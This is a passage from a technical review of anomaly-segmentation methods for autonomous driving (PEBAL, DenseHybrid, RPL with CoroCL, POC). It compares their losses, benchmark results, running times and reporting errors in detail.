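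| WideResNet38 | SynBoost | 60.6 / 31.0 | 66.4 / 25.6 | 38.2 / 64.8 |
| WideResNet38 | PEBAL | 58.8 / 4.8 | 92.1 / 1.5 | 45.1 / 44.6 |
| ResNet101 | Untrained free energy | 25.8 / 32.3 | 31.7 / 37.3 | 24.4 / 63.4 |
| ResNet101 | SynBoost | 41.0 / 34.5 | 48.4 / 47.7 | 41.8 / 59.7 |
| ResNet101 | PEBAL | 59.8 / 6.5 | 82.7 / 6.8 | 62.4 / 28.3 |

PEBAL has by far the lowest FPR95 in every comparison. Tian and colleagues write that it beats earlier methods by a large margin on all three sets with either network, but with the larger network SynBoost has a slightly higher AP on the real Fishyscapes images. SynBoost ranks the easier outlier pixels as well as PEBAL does but misses many of the hard ones. PEBAL's training seems to help most with those hard pixels.

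Tian and colleagues acknowledge that PEBAL is less effective on RoadAnomaly, which they attribute to the dataset's more diverse and realistic objects. With the larger network, a threshold that catches 95% of outlier pixels also flags 45% of inlier pixels. The smaller network's AP is 17 points higher, although it segments Cityscapes less well. A third network, Nvidia's WideResNet38 trained on the standard Cityscapes split, reached 44.4% AP, close to the larger network. Better segmentation of familiar streets therefore does not guarantee better detection in unfamiliar ones, so PEBAL results should be reported with both the segmentation network and the test set.

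On the hidden Fishyscapes test images, PEBAL beats SynBoost in AP by one point on Lost & Found (44.2% against 43.2%) and by 20 points on Static (92.4% against 72.6%). On Lost & Found, which consists of real images, its FPR95 is 7.6% against SynBoost's 15.8%. The outlier head of Bevandić and colleagues still has the best AP on Static, 96.8% in the version that Tian and colleagues list. Tian and colleagues claim the state of the art only among methods that use outlier data but neither retrain the network nor add another one. PEBAL's place in that group is debatable, because *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Choi, Jeong and Choi, 2023) lists it among the methods that retrain.

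Liu and colleagues, a group that introduced RPL and includes several of PEBAL's developers, later published street photographs in which PEBAL misses an unknown object in one scene and flags ordinary pixels as unknown in three others. They chose these scenes to show RPL's advantage, so the examples don't indicate how often PEBAL makes such errors.

### Which loss does the work

Tian and colleagues trained the larger network with different parts of the loss and tested each version on LostAndFound. All versions used the same kind of pasted objects.

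| Training loss | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class with entropy maximisation | 69.02 | 8.03 |
| Energy margins only | 70.24 | 8.92 |
| Abstention only, fixed penalty | 72.73 | 3.81 |
| Energy margins and abstention, adaptive penalty | 77.19 | 1.19 |
| The same with smoothness and sparsity terms | 78.29 | 0.81 |

The PEBAL paper concludes from the fourth row that joint training works and that the adaptive penalty matters, but only the first conclusion follows. Compared with the third row, the fourth adds energy margins and also makes the penalty adaptive, and the table has no version with energy margins and a fixed penalty to separate the two effects. Such a version might score almost as well, because the penalty changes the loss so little between −12 and −6. The last two terms add about one point of AP, no more than the difference between the two loss weights.

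Choi and colleagues' results extend the comparison to other test sets. They trained the larger network with only the energy margins, using PEBAL's settings except for a smaller batch size. The abstention figures come from Tian and colleagues, whose Deep Gamblers baseline has the same LostAndFound results as the abstention-only row above. Each cell shows AP followed by FPR95.

| Training loss | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Fishyscapes Static | RoadAnomaly |
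|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention only | 31.3 / 10.2 | 84.6 / 3.4 | 23.3 / 65.1 |
| Energy margins only | 45.6 / 8.2 | 89.1 / 2.6 | 32.6 / 53.0 |
| PEBAL | 58.8 / 4.8 | 92.1 / 1.5 | 45.1 / 44.6 |

On LostAndFound, where the background is only road, abstention alone did better than energy margins alone. With whole street scenes as background, energy margins alone did better. Combining the two did best on every set, and on the two sets of real photographs it added about 13 points of AP to the energy margins. The abstention loss therefore helps substantially, but it is unclear whether the gain comes from the adaptive penalty, the extra class itself or the smoothness term.

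Choi and colleagues also found a weakness in the standard energy loss, which treats all wrong labels alike even though some are much more common than others. When they pasted COCO objects into 10,000 scenes, the original network labelled 15% of the pasted pixels as road, another 15% as person and 12% as truck, but only 0.1% as traffic light. Their version of the loss gives more weight and a higher margin to pasted pixels that the network assigns to the most common wrong classes. With their settings, a pasted pixel confidently labelled road must reach an energy of about −4.6 instead of −6.

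Putting this loss into PEBAL raised AP on the real Fishyscapes validation images from 58.8% to 67.1% and lowered FPR95 from 4.8% to 2.9%. On the hidden test images, AP rose from 44.2% to 51.8%. On RoadAnomaly, AP fell from 45.1% to 43.6%, but FPR95 improved by three points. The weighting probably suits Fishyscapes because its obstacles lie on the road, the class that the new loss weights most heavily. When Choi and colleagues reversed the weights in the loss without abstention, FPR95 on the Fishyscapes images rose to 31.3%. However, AP on RoadAnomaly was 41.2%, higher than with either the plain or the balanced loss.

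### Training and running time

Tian and colleagues timed three methods on an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card.

| Method | Trained parameters | Training time per epoch | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 1.3 million | 12 minutes | 0.55 s |
| Meta-OoD (entropy maximisation) | 137.1 million | 26 minutes | 0.85 s |
| SynBoost | 157.3 million | 33 minutes | 1.95 s |

PEBAL's epochs are shorter, but it needs 20 of them, which take about four hours. The four epochs that Chan and colleagues used for this network would take under two hours. PEBAL does use less memory, because each training step has to update only about one hundredth as many parameters.

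PEBAL takes 0.55 seconds per image, which is slow for use in a car. Nearly all of that time must go to the segmentation network, since a sum of exponentials and a small blur need little computation. Meta-OoD uses the same type of network and an equally simple pixel score, so its region classifier probably accounts for the additional 0.3 seconds. Times for the same method also differ between laboratories. SynBoost took 1.95 seconds here, but *DenseHybrid* (Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić, 2022) reports 1.06 seconds on the same model of card.

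### DenseHybrid: a likelihood and a classifier

DenseHybrid, published in the same year, also raises the free energy of pasted objects, but it adds a separate classifier instead of an extra class. A classifier trained to tell inliers from stand-in outliers may fail on objects unlike any of the stand-ins. A model that estimates how likely an image patch is under the training data needs no stand-ins, but it often gives unfamiliar patches a high likelihood too. Because the two fail in different ways, Grcić and colleagues combine them in the hope that each will detect objects the other misses.

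The likelihood comes from the ordinary logits. Grcić and colleagues read exp(z(c)) as the likelihood, up to a constant factor, of seeing this patch together with class c. Summing over the classes gives the likelihood of the patch itself, and minus the logarithm of that sum is the free energy. The constant factor is the same for every pixel, so it does not affect the ranking and they never compute it. The classifier is a small branch that takes the features just before the last layer and estimates P(out), the probability that the pixel is an outlier. The anomaly score is

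score = log P(out) + E

In an invented example, a road pixel with E = −10 and P(out) = 0.01 scores −14.6. A pixel on a box that the network mistakes for road may have the same energy, but if the classifier gives it P(out) = 0.9, it scores −10.1. A pixel on an animal unlike any pasted object might get a P(out) of only 0.05, but with an energy of −3 it still scores −6.0, the highest of the three. The classifier mainly lowers the scores of ordinary pixels. Raising P(out) from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.7 to the score, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.001 subtracts 6.2.

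Training uses street images with pasted objects from ADE20k, a general scene dataset. The loss trains class prediction on inlier pixels, trains the classifier on both inlier and pasted pixels, and raises the free energy of pasted pixels. It has no margins, so it keeps raising that energy, whereas PEBAL stops at a fixed value. Grcić and colleagues rely on cross-entropy for inliers and use no separate energy term for them.

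The PEBAL paper tests the method's parts separately on the Fishyscapes validation images. It reports means and standard deviations over the last three epochs of training, which do not show how much the results would differ between separate training runs.

| Score | Lost & Found AP | Lost & Found FPR95 | Static AP | Static FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 42.9 ± 4.2 | 42.1 ± 7.0 | 47.8 ± 5.0 | 41.6 ± 8.3 |
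| Free energy only | 60.5 ± 2.6 | 7.4 ± 0.8 | 54.2 ± 2.1 | 6.2 ± 0.7 |
| Both | 63.8 ± 2.9 | 6.1 ± 0.7 | 60.0 ± 2.0 | 4.9 ± 0.6 |

Adding the classifier to the trained free energy raises AP by three to six points. The classifier on its own misses many outlier pixels, which fits the argument that it recognises mainly what it has trained on. Free energy trained on pasted objects is therefore the main source of accuracy in both PEBAL and DenseHybrid.

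On the hidden Lost & Found test images, DenseHybrid and PEBAL have almost equal AP, at 43.9% and 44.2%. DenseHybrid has a slightly lower FPR95, at 6.2% against 7.6%. On the blended objects of Static, DenseHybrid's AP is far lower, at 72.3% against 92.4%. Choi and colleagues list a later DenseHybrid entry with an AP of 47.1% on Lost & Found and 80.2% on Static.

Grcić and colleagues also report an AP of 78.0% on RoadAnomaly21 and 87.1% on RoadObstacle21, well ahead of every other method in their table. The table omits maximised entropy, which had reached 85.5% and 85.1%. For this benchmark they also trained on street images from Vistas and WildDash 2, so part of the advantage over detectors trained only on Cityscapes may come from more varied roads.

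Distance affects DenseHybrid less than it affects SynBoost. On LostAndFound obstacles between 5 and 10 metres from the camera, SynBoost has an AP of 93.7% and DenseHybrid 90.7%. Between 45 and 50 metres, SynBoost falls to 53.3% and DenseHybrid only to 82.1%. SynBoost's low working resolution probably explains much of this, since distant obstacles cover few pixels.

DenseHybrid adds very little computation. With a light segmentation network, it raised the time for a two-megapixel image from 60.9 to 63.7 milliseconds, which allows almost 16 images per second. PEBAL's score should add about as little computation on the same network, so the large gap between this time and PEBAL's 0.55 seconds is probably due more to the segmentation networks than to the detectors.

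The usual accuracy figures understate its effect on the known classes. Grcić and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of outlier pixels in one town of the synthetic StreetHazards dataset, applied it to another town, and replaced the class label of every flagged pixel with "unknown". They measured mean IoU over the known classes, counting wrongly flagged pixels and missed outliers as errors. Mean IoU fell from 63.0% without unknown objects to 45.8% in this test with DenseHybrid, and from 65.0% to 35.1% with maximum softmax probability. DenseHybrid therefore gives better labels once unknown objects appear, but false alarms and missed objects still lower its mean IoU by 17 points.

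## 2023: RPL adds a trained module to a frozen network

PEBAL and DenseHybrid raise the free energy of pasted objects by retraining the segmentation network. Residual pattern learning (RPL) keeps that network frozen and trains a side branch to raise the free energy. Liu and colleagues, who presented RPL at ICCV 2023, also wanted to make detection more reliable under context shift, such as a move from city streets to country roads. They argue that earlier entropy and energy losses treat every pixel separately and ignore how unknown objects relate to their surroundings, so a detector may flag ordinary ground that looks unfamiliar.

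### Two paths through one segmentation head

The segmentation network is DeepLabv3+, as in PEBAL. Its backbone turns the photograph into 4,096 features per position. An atrous spatial pyramid pooling (ASPP) block combines the features at each position with those at several distances around it and reduces the result to 256 features. The network joins these to 48 finer features from an early layer, and the segmentation head turns the 304 features into 19 logits.

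RPL's module has nearly the same structure as ASPP and starts mostly from ASPP's trained weights. It reads the backbone's features and produces 304 numbers of its own, which RPL adds to the 304 that enter the head. Write f for the original features and r for the module's output. Then

- the class label comes from the logits head(f)
- the anomaly score is the free energy of the logits head(f + r), with the same kind of smoothing as in PEBAL

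The module's output is called a residual because it corrects existing features. If r is zero, the two paths give the same logits. To flag a suitcase on the road, the module must output a correction that makes the frozen head give every class a small logit.

The backbone runs once for both paths, so the extra work is one pass through the module and a second pass through the head. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *OoDDINO*, measured 4.56 images per second for RPL, or about 0.22 seconds per image. The module has 30.9 million trained parameters, about 24 times as many as PEBAL trains but less than a quarter as many as Meta-OoD trains.

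RPL cannot change the labels, because they come from the unmodified path. Mean IoU on the Cityscapes test set is 82.46% with or without it, compared with 82.06% for DenseHybrid, 81.51% for Meta-OoD and 81.19% for PEBAL. Segmentation accuracy alone is a weak reason to prefer RPL, because PEBAL could also keep the original labels with little extra computation. PEBAL retrains only the last block of the network, so a car could use the original block for the labels and the retrained one for the score.

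False alarms can also erase correct labels, even though RPL leaves the network's labels unchanged, if the car replaces the label of every flagged pixel with "unknown". Liu and colleagues ran RPL on the StreetHazards test that Grcić and colleagues had used for DenseHybrid, and mean IoU fell from 65.0% to 58.1% in one test town and 54.4% in the other. RPL lost 7 to 11 points, much less than DenseHybrid, which scored 46.1% and 45.3% in the same towns.

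### Copying the frozen network on inlier pixels

RPL trains on Cityscapes scenes with pasted COCO objects. On inlier pixels, the module learns to leave the output roughly as it was. Let p be the class probabilities from the frozen path, q those from the modified path, c the class with the largest p, and H the entropy. The loss for an inlier pixel is

−log q(c) + (H(p) − H(q))²

The first term rewards the modified path for giving the same label as the frozen one, and the second rewards it for being equally uncertain. Neither term uses the human annotations, so if the frozen network labels a fence as a wall, the module learns to reproduce the mistake. This is sensible because the module is meant to find unknown objects, not to correct labels.

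The two terms conflict where the frozen network's prediction is uncertain. For the border pixel from the first section, with logits (10, 9.8, 1), the frozen network gives a road probability of 0.55 and a sidewalk probability of 0.45. The label term alone would push the road probability towards 1. With natural logarithms, the combined loss is lowest when the modified path gives a road probability of about 0.87, so the module fits the label but keeps only part of the frozen network's uncertainty. Liu and colleagues name the remaining uncertainty on inlier pixels as a limitation of RPL and leave its reduction to future work.

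### An energy loss that stops at zero

For outlier pixels, RPL uses what Liu and colleagues call the positive energy loss:

max(−E, 0)

E is the free energy on the modified path. A pasted outlier pixel with an energy of −10 adds 10 to the loss, and one with an energy of 0 or more adds nothing. The total over all outlier pixels has a weight of 0.05 relative to the inlier loss.

PEBAL instead squares any violation of its two margins, −12 for inlier pixels and −6 for outlier pixels. The table compares the losses before weighting.

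| Free energy | PEBAL, inlier pixel | PEBAL, outlier pixel | RPL, outlier pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 0 | 81 | 15 |
| −12 | 0 | 36 | 12 |
| −8 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| −6 | 36 | 0 | 6 |
| −2 | 100 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 144 | 0 | 0 |

RPL has no energy term for inlier pixels. Liu and colleagues argue that inlier pixels greatly outnumber outlier pixels, so a loss that covers both converges poorly on the outliers. They add that their loss has no margins to tune, but this is because they fixed the margin at zero in advance, and the weight of 0.05 still has to be chosen.

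When the free energy is zero, the exponentials of the 19 logits sum to 1, so no logit can be above zero. If all 19 are equal, each is −2.94. Meta-OoD's entropy loss is at its minimum when the logits are equal, whatever their level, but the positive energy loss continues to lower them until the sum of exponentials reaches 1.

This makes zero a natural threshold. Training raises the energy of pasted pixels only until it reaches zero, while most inlier pixels should keep the much lower energies from the frozen network. A developer can therefore choose the threshold without looking at test labels. PEBAL's margins leave a gap of six units, with no particular reason to choose one threshold within it over another. Energies on new images may also fall far outside that gap. In Liu and colleagues' histograms for the obstacle track's validation images, the energy axis runs from roughly −60 to −15 for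 the margin loss and from −15 to 15 for the positive energy loss.

But the losses do not guarantee that the energy of inlier pixels stays below zero. Both terms of the inlier loss depend only on probabilities, which do not change when every logit shifts by the same amount. For example, a road pixel with logits (10, 2, 1) has an energy of about −10. Subtracting 11 from each logit leaves the inlier loss unchanged but raises the energy to about +1, so a threshold of zero flags the road. PEBAL's inlier margin would penalise this heavily. In RPL, only the frozen head and the module's starting weights work against such a shift, and how far the energy of typical road pixels lies below zero depends on the segmentation network.

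### What the losses and the frozen head contribute

Liu and colleagues trained versions of the module with different losses. The table gives AP, then FPR95, in percent, on the validation images of Fishyscapes and the two SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks, and on RoadAnomaly. None of these versions uses the contrastive training described below.

| Version | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Anomaly track | Obstacle track | RoadAnomaly |
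|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy maximisation | 52.1 / 5.0 | 60.8 / 27.6 | 80.9 / 2.5 | 49.2 / 28.6 |
| Energy margins | 51.5 / 6.6 | 70.2 / 28.2 | 71.4 / 1.6 | 52.7 / 34.4 |
| Positive energy | 56.9 / 4.5 | 73.7 / 26.6 | 92.4 / 0.5 | 57.3 / 32.0 |
| Positive energy and entropy matching | 63.7 / 3.8 | 76.4 / 25.7 | 93.3 / 0.4 | 63.0 / 30.7 |
| Positive energy, module as its own classifier | 32.6 / 17.2 | 69.0 / 29.7 | 83.1 / 1.0 | 58.0 / 33.7 |

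Replacing the margins with the positive energy loss helps most on the obstacle track, where AP rises by 21 points. The objects there are small, which fits the argument that the margin loss neglects rare outlier pixels. On the blended objects of Fishyscapes Static, which the table omits, the margins have a slightly higher AP (89.1% against 88.1%). Matching the entropy adds another six or seven points on the Lost & Found and RoadAnomaly images. But none of the energy losses beats plain entropy maximisation on RoadAnomaly's FPR95.

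The second row also roughly shows what the module adds. Choi and colleagues trained the last block of the same type of network with energy margins alone and got an AP of 32.6% and an FPR95 of 53.0% on RoadAnomaly. RPL's module, trained with a similar loss, got an AP of 52.7% and an FPR95 of 34.4%. The gap was smaller on Lost & Found, at 45.6% against 51.5%. The two groups did not use identical settings, but a larger module with access to the backbone's features seems to generalise better than a retrained last block.

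The last row is a test of whether the frozen head matters. Here the module classifies pixels directly instead of passing its output through the head. Compared with the third row, which uses the same energy loss, AP falls from 56.9% to 32.6% on Lost & Found and from 88.1% to 54.3% on Static, and FPR95 on Lost & Found rises from 4.5% to 17.2%. On RoadAnomaly, however, the stand-alone version is about as good, with a slightly higher AP.

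Resolution may explain this pattern. The head receives 48 features from an early layer, which preserve fine detail, and a module that bypasses the head does not receive them. This would affect the detection of small street obstacles more than that of the animals and machines in RoadAnomaly, which are often larger. Another possible cause is that the stand-alone version has to relearn the known classes without the head. The experiment does not separate the two causes.

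### CoroCL: comparing pixels across scenes

Context-robust contrastive learning (CoroCL) is the part of RPL that addresses context shift. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal representations to examples of the same kind and different ones to examples of different kinds. In CoroCL, the examples are single pixels of two kinds, inlier and outlier.

Training uses the street scenes with pasted objects and also whole COCO photographs, which show the objects in their own surroundings. A small extra layer turns the module's features at each pixel into an embedding, a list of 304 numbers. CoroCL then picks random pixels from the street scenes as anchors and compares each with other sampled pixels:

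| Anchor, always from a street scene | Positives, pulled closer | Negatives, pushed away |
|---|---|---|
| Inlier pixel, such as asphalt | Inlier pixels in street scenes; background in COCO photographs | Pasted objects; labelled objects in COCO photographs |
| Pixel of a pasted object | Other pasted-object pixels; labelled objects in COCO photographs | Inlier pixels in street scenes; background in COCO photographs |

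For an anchor r and a positive p, the loss is

−log [ exp(r·p / 0.1) / ( exp(r·p / 0.1) + Σ exp(r·n / 0.1) ) ]

The sum runs over the negatives n, and the dot product r·p measures how similar two embeddings are. If an asphalt pixel has a similarity of 0.8 with a patch of meadow and 0.5 with a pasted suitcase, the only negative, the loss is about 0.05. Swapping the two similarities raises the loss to about 3.05. Dividing the similarities by 0.1 makes the loss sensitive to such small differences.

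In this training, "inlier" covers more than the Cityscapes classes. COCO labels objects, and CoroCL treats everything else in the photograph as inlier. In a picture of a boat, the water is therefore an inlier, although no Cityscapes class fits it. On the COCO photographs, the module learns to separate objects from their surroundings rather than unknown classes from known ones. The street scenes keep it from flagging every object, because cars and people are inliers there. Learning to separate objects from their surroundings may be well suited to driving on a country road, because the detector is then less likely to flag the ground merely for being unfamiliar.

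Liu and colleagues discard the extra layer after training, so CoroCL adds no computation when the detector runs. It affects the anomaly score only through the features that the module uses for both tasks.

### Contrast or countryside?

CoroCL lowers FPR95 on RoadAnomaly from 30.66% to 17.74% and raises AP from 63.0% to 71.6%. On the ten validation images of the anomaly track, FPR95 falls from 25.7% to 7.2%. No other change to the loss lowers FPR95 nearly as much on these two sets, but CoroCL simultaneously adds a contrastive loss and exposes the module to scenes from outside the city.

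The supplement varies where the compared pixels come from. The cells again give AP, then FPR95.

| Pixels in the contrastive loss | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Anomaly track | Obstacle track | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrastive loss | 63.7 / 3.8 | 76.4 / 25.7 | 93.3 / 0.4 | 63.0 / 30.7 |
| Street scenes only | 67.4 / 4.3 | 77.8 / 21.9 | 92.1 / 6.4 | 62.6 / 25.8 |
| COCO photographs only | 56.8 / 7.0 | 86.6 / 9.4 | 95.9 / 0.1 | 69.9 / 21.0 |
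| Street anchors, compared with both (CoroCL) | 70.6 / 2.5 | 88.6 / 7.2 | 96.9 / 0.1 | 71.6 / 17.7 |
| Anchors from both, compared with both | 60.7 / 4.9 | 82.9 / 15.3 | 96.6 / 0.1 | 69.0 / 19.6 |

Applying the contrastive loss only within street scenes accounts for 4.8 points of the 12.9-point drop in FPR95 on RoadAnomaly and none of the gain in AP. On the anomaly track, it accounts for about a fifth of the drop in FPR95. Most of the improvement on unfamiliar roads therefore requires adding COCO photographs to the training. On Lost & Found, whose streets look more like those in Cityscapes, contrast within street scenes accounts for about half of the gain in AP, while contrast within COCO photographs alone gives worse results than no contrast.

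The contrastive loss may still be important, because no version trains on COCO photographs without it. Such a version is possible, since the inlier loss only trains the module to copy the frozen network, which produces an output for a meadow as well as for a street, and the positive energy loss could apply to the labelled objects. If that version came close to 17.74%, the photographs would explain the result. Liu and colleagues have released their code, and *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (2024) describes rerunning it with other outlier data and otherwise default settings, so the test should not be hard to run.

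Meta-OoD's results are some indirect evidence that the photographs help. It trains on whole COCO images without a contrastive loss, and on the anomaly track it did much better than RPL's module did when trained with the same entropy loss on pasted objects. But Meta-OoD also retrains the whole network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the photographs.

The COCO photographs add more than new backgrounds. Their objects have natural lighting and no cut-out edges, so the module cannot recognise them by traces of pasting. COCO also contains cows, sheep and horses, and RoadAnomaly contains many animals. Tian and colleagues excluded both Cityscapes classes and objects that appear in their test sets, but Liu and colleagues mention excluding only Cityscapes classes. The module may therefore have seen similar animals in fields during training, which would help it on RoadAnomaly.

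The gain also depends on small design choices. When two layers produce the embeddings instead of one, AP on RoadAnomaly is 62.6% or 63.8%, depending on whether the layers include a normalisation step. That is about the same as without CoroCL, although FPR95 still improves to between 21% and 22%. Liu and colleagues compared these designs on the same images they used for the final results and give a single figure for each, so some of the last few points of the gain may be luck.

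### False alarms at the zero threshold

AP and FPR95 don't measure whether zero works as a threshold. Liu and colleagues tested this on the Cityscapes validation images, which have about 1.8 million scored pixels each. These images count as free of unknown objects once the void pixels are excluded, so every flagged pixel is a false alarm.

| Version | Weight of the outlier loss | Falsely flagged pixels per image | Share of the image |
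|---|---|---|---|
| RPL with CoroCL | 0.05 | 1,949 | 0.11% |
| RPL | 0.05 | 4,361 | 0.24% |
| RPL | 0.10 | 10,785 | 0.60% |
| RPL | 0.15 | 19,837 | 1.10% |

The best version wrongly flags fewer pixels than the roughly 2,700 that an average obstacle covers in the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images. This is a good result for a threshold not fitted to test labels. CoroCL more than halves the number of wrongly flagged pixels, even though the images show city streets.

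Tripling the weight of the outlier loss multiplies the false alarms by 4.5. Liu and colleagues explain that the module becomes more sensitive to outliers. The lack of an energy term for inlier pixels probably contributes, since little prevents a loss that raises the energy of pasted pixels more strongly from also raising the energy of similar-looking street. The choice of weight therefore affects how many pixels exceed a fixed threshold.

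Liu and colleagues do not report how many outlier pixels a threshold of zero catches, so the threshold that keeps the count low could also miss objects. The validation images are also an easy test, because they come from the same dataset as the training images and Nvidia probably used many of them to train the segmentation network. A count on country roads would test calibration better, but the paper does not include one. The average of 1,949 pixels could also come from very different masks, with scattered specks in every image or one large false region in every tenth image.

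### Two reporting problems

RPL's advantage over PEBAL depends heavily on the segmentation network, and the paper obscures this. Its RoadAnomaly table lists PEBAL with an AP of 45.10% and an FPR95 of 44.58% on the large WideResNet38 network. The text, however, reports that RPL improves on PEBAL by 9.24 points of AP and 10.54 points of FPR95. Those margins fit PEBAL's better results on the smaller ResNet101, 62.37% and 28.29%, so the text appears to compare RPL on one network with PEBAL on another.

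The supplement includes RPL results with ResNet101, which allow a comparison on each network. The cells give AP, then FPR95.

| Network | Method | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Fishyscapes Static | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet38 | PEBAL | 58.8 / 4.8 | 92.1 / 1.5 | 45.1 / 44.6 |
| WideResNet38 | RPL with CoroCL | 70.6 / 2.5 | 92.5 / 0.9 | 71.6 / 17.7 |
| ResNet101 | PEBAL | 59.8 / 6.5 | 82.7 / 6.8 | 62.4 / 28.3 |
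| ResNet101 | RPL with CoroCL | 60.1 / 8.8 | 89.9 / 1.6 | 65.4 / 24.5 |

With WideResNet38, RPL's AP on RoadAnomaly is 26.5 points higher than PEBAL's. With ResNet101 the lead is three points, and on the real Fishyscapes images the two methods have almost the same AP, while PEBAL has the lower FPR95. The two papers' ResNet101 networks may not be identical, because their untrained free energy scores differ slightly. Still, RPL has a clearly large advantage on real photographs only with WideResNet38, and much of that advantage is due to PEBAL's poor result with that network.

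The other problem is in the maximum softmax baseline on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, which RPL's table lists with an FPR95 of 10.36% and an AP of 40.34%. In the PEBAL paper, entropy has an AP of 10.36% and an FPR95 of 40.34% on the same images, and the area under the ROC curve is 90.82% in both papers. Someone seems to have copied the entropy row under the wrong name and swapped its AP and FPR95. Liu, Xiao and colleagues repeat the row unchanged in 2025.

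The mistake makes the baseline look far stronger than it is, so it does not favour RPL. But it can mislead readers about how much training on outliers helps, because an AP of 40% without that training would be close to Meta-OoD's 41.3%. Tian and colleagues report an AP of only 4.6% for maximum softmax with this network.

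## 2021 to 2026: When detectors trained on synthetic outliers find real objects

RPL's lead over PEBAL depends on the test images as well as the segmentation network. Liu and colleagues collected results on four test sets with hidden labels, two from Fishyscapes and two from SegmentMeIfYouCan. All detectors use DeepLabv3+ with the large WideResNet38. Each table cell shows AP, then FPR95, in percent. Maximised entropy is Meta-OoD without its region classifier.

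| Detector | Fishyscapes Static | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Anomaly track | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynBoost | 72.6 / 18.8 | 43.2 / 15.8 | 56.4 / 61.9 | 71.3 / 3.2 |
| Maximised entropy | 86.6 / 8.6 | 30.0 / 35.1 | 85.5 / 15.0 | 85.1 / 0.8 |
| DenseHybrid | 72.3 / 5.5 | 43.9 / 6.2 | 42.1 / 62.3 | 80.8 / 6.0 |
| PEBAL | 92.4 / 1.7 | 44.2 / 7.6 | 49.1 / 40.8 | 5.0 / 12.7 |
| RPL with CoroCL | 96.0 / 0.5 | 54.0 / 2.3 | 83.5 / 11.7 | 85.9 / 0.6 |

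RPL is the only detector with an AP above 50% on all four sets. PEBAL comes second on Static and last on the obstacle track. Maximised entropy has the best AP on the anomaly track and the worst on Lost & Found.

### Object size, background and surroundings

Object size affects AP even when a detector's error rates stay the same. Suppose a detector flags every outlier pixel and 1% of the inlier pixels. On the anomaly track, where outliers fill 13.8% of the image and evaluated inliers fill 82.2%, 94% of the flagged pixels would be outliers. On the Lost & Found validation images, where these shares are 0.23% and 81.1%, only 22% would be. The large outliers on the anomaly track therefore raise every detector's AP, so 42% for DenseHybrid and 49% for PEBAL are weaker results than the same scores would be on smaller objects.

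Maximised entropy has a low AP on Fishyscapes Lost & Found largely because the benchmark scores the whole street. Its AP there is 30.0%, compared with 77.9% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's LostAndFound images, which come from the same recordings but are scored only on the road. Entropy is high at borders between known classes, and most of these borders lie off the road.

Neither obstacle size nor background explains PEBAL's 5% on the obstacle track, since its AP is 78% on LostAndFound, which also has small obstacles and scores only the road. The track's obstacles are not especially hard for the network either. In their supplement, Liu and colleagues report that plain free energy from the same network, before any training on outliers, had an AP of 34.4% on the track's 30 public validation images, compared with 10.5% for PEBAL. PEBAL's training therefore lowered AP on these images, although it raised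 AP from 16% to 59% on Lost & Found.

The remaining possible explanations are the surroundings and the objects themselves. The obstacle track has different cameras and road surfaces, and some of its images show night or snow. An AP this low means that a lot of ordinary road gets higher anomaly scores than most of the obstacles, which suggests that the surroundings are the cause. The retrained last block seems to be the part that fails. When Liu and colleagues combined PEBAL with RPL's added module, AP on the validation images rose to 84.2%.

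SynBoost is weaker on small objects, since its AP falls on distant LostAndFound obstacles. In the same test, Grcić and colleagues found that the AP of the untrained maximum logit stays between 70% and 78% from 5 to 50 metres. SynBoost's AP is much higher than that at close range but lower beyond 25 metres.

The high scores on Static are harder to interpret because its objects are pasted, as in the training of PEBAL and RPL, but its backgrounds also come from Cityscapes, so there is little context shift. Training on pasted objects does not guarantee a high score on Static. DenseHybrid did so and reached only 72.3%, less than maximised entropy reached without pasted objects.

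Training on more varied streets gives further evidence on context shift. When Grcić and colleagues added images from Vistas and WildDash 2 to the training data, DenseHybrid's AP on the anomaly track was 78.0%, compared with 42.1% in the table, but they also used a different segmentation network. The comparison is cleaner for RPL. With the same two datasets added, its AP rose from 83.5% to 90.8% on the anomaly track and from 54.0% to 59.4% on Lost & Found, but stayed at 96% on Static.

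### One class of outliers is almost enough on Fishyscapes

Tian and colleagues trained PEBAL on random subsets of the COCO classes and repeated each test with six random seeds. With 1% of the classes, the outliers came from a single class, sometimes one unlikely to appear on a road, such as a clock or a dining table. The figures are mean percentages on the Fishyscapes validation images. The first row shows free energy without outlier training.

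| Share of COCO classes | Lost & Found AP | Lost & Found FPR95 | Static AP | Static FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 41.8 | 41.7 | 17.8 |
| 1% | 53.6 | 7.0 | 85.8 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 55.1 | 5.8 | 91.4 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 57.9 | 5.1 | 91.9 | 1.6 |

Training PEBAL on a single outlier class gives about nine tenths of the gain in AP on Lost & Found, so it can't work mainly by recognising the objects it trained on. A network trained only on pasted clocks gives high scores to real boxes and pallets, probably because it has learned to lower its logits wherever the features fit no known class well. The number of examples also mattered little. With all the classes but only 5% of the outlier samples, AP was 54.3% on Lost & Found and 89.1% on Static.

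These tests provide little evidence about performance on country roads or in snow. The scenes in both sets resemble the training images or come from the same dataset, and Tian and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on RoadAnomaly, where PEBAL is weak even with the full variety of outliers. They also used results on these same validation images to choose which version of the trained network to keep. On the hidden Lost & Found images, PEBAL with all its outliers has an AP of 44%, so the one-class versions would probably score lower there as well.

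Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* that methods use different outlier datasets and that little research examines how this choice affects the results. The few tests that retrain one detector on different outliers come mostly from groups proposing a new way to generate them.

### Retraining RPL on more realistic outliers

*Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* replaces pasting with a procedure called POC:

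1. A segmentation model that accepts text prompts finds the road, and POC picks a random region on it.
2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, paints an object such as a cat into that region.
3. The segmentation model outlines the new object, which provides the training label. If it finds no cat, POC discards the image.
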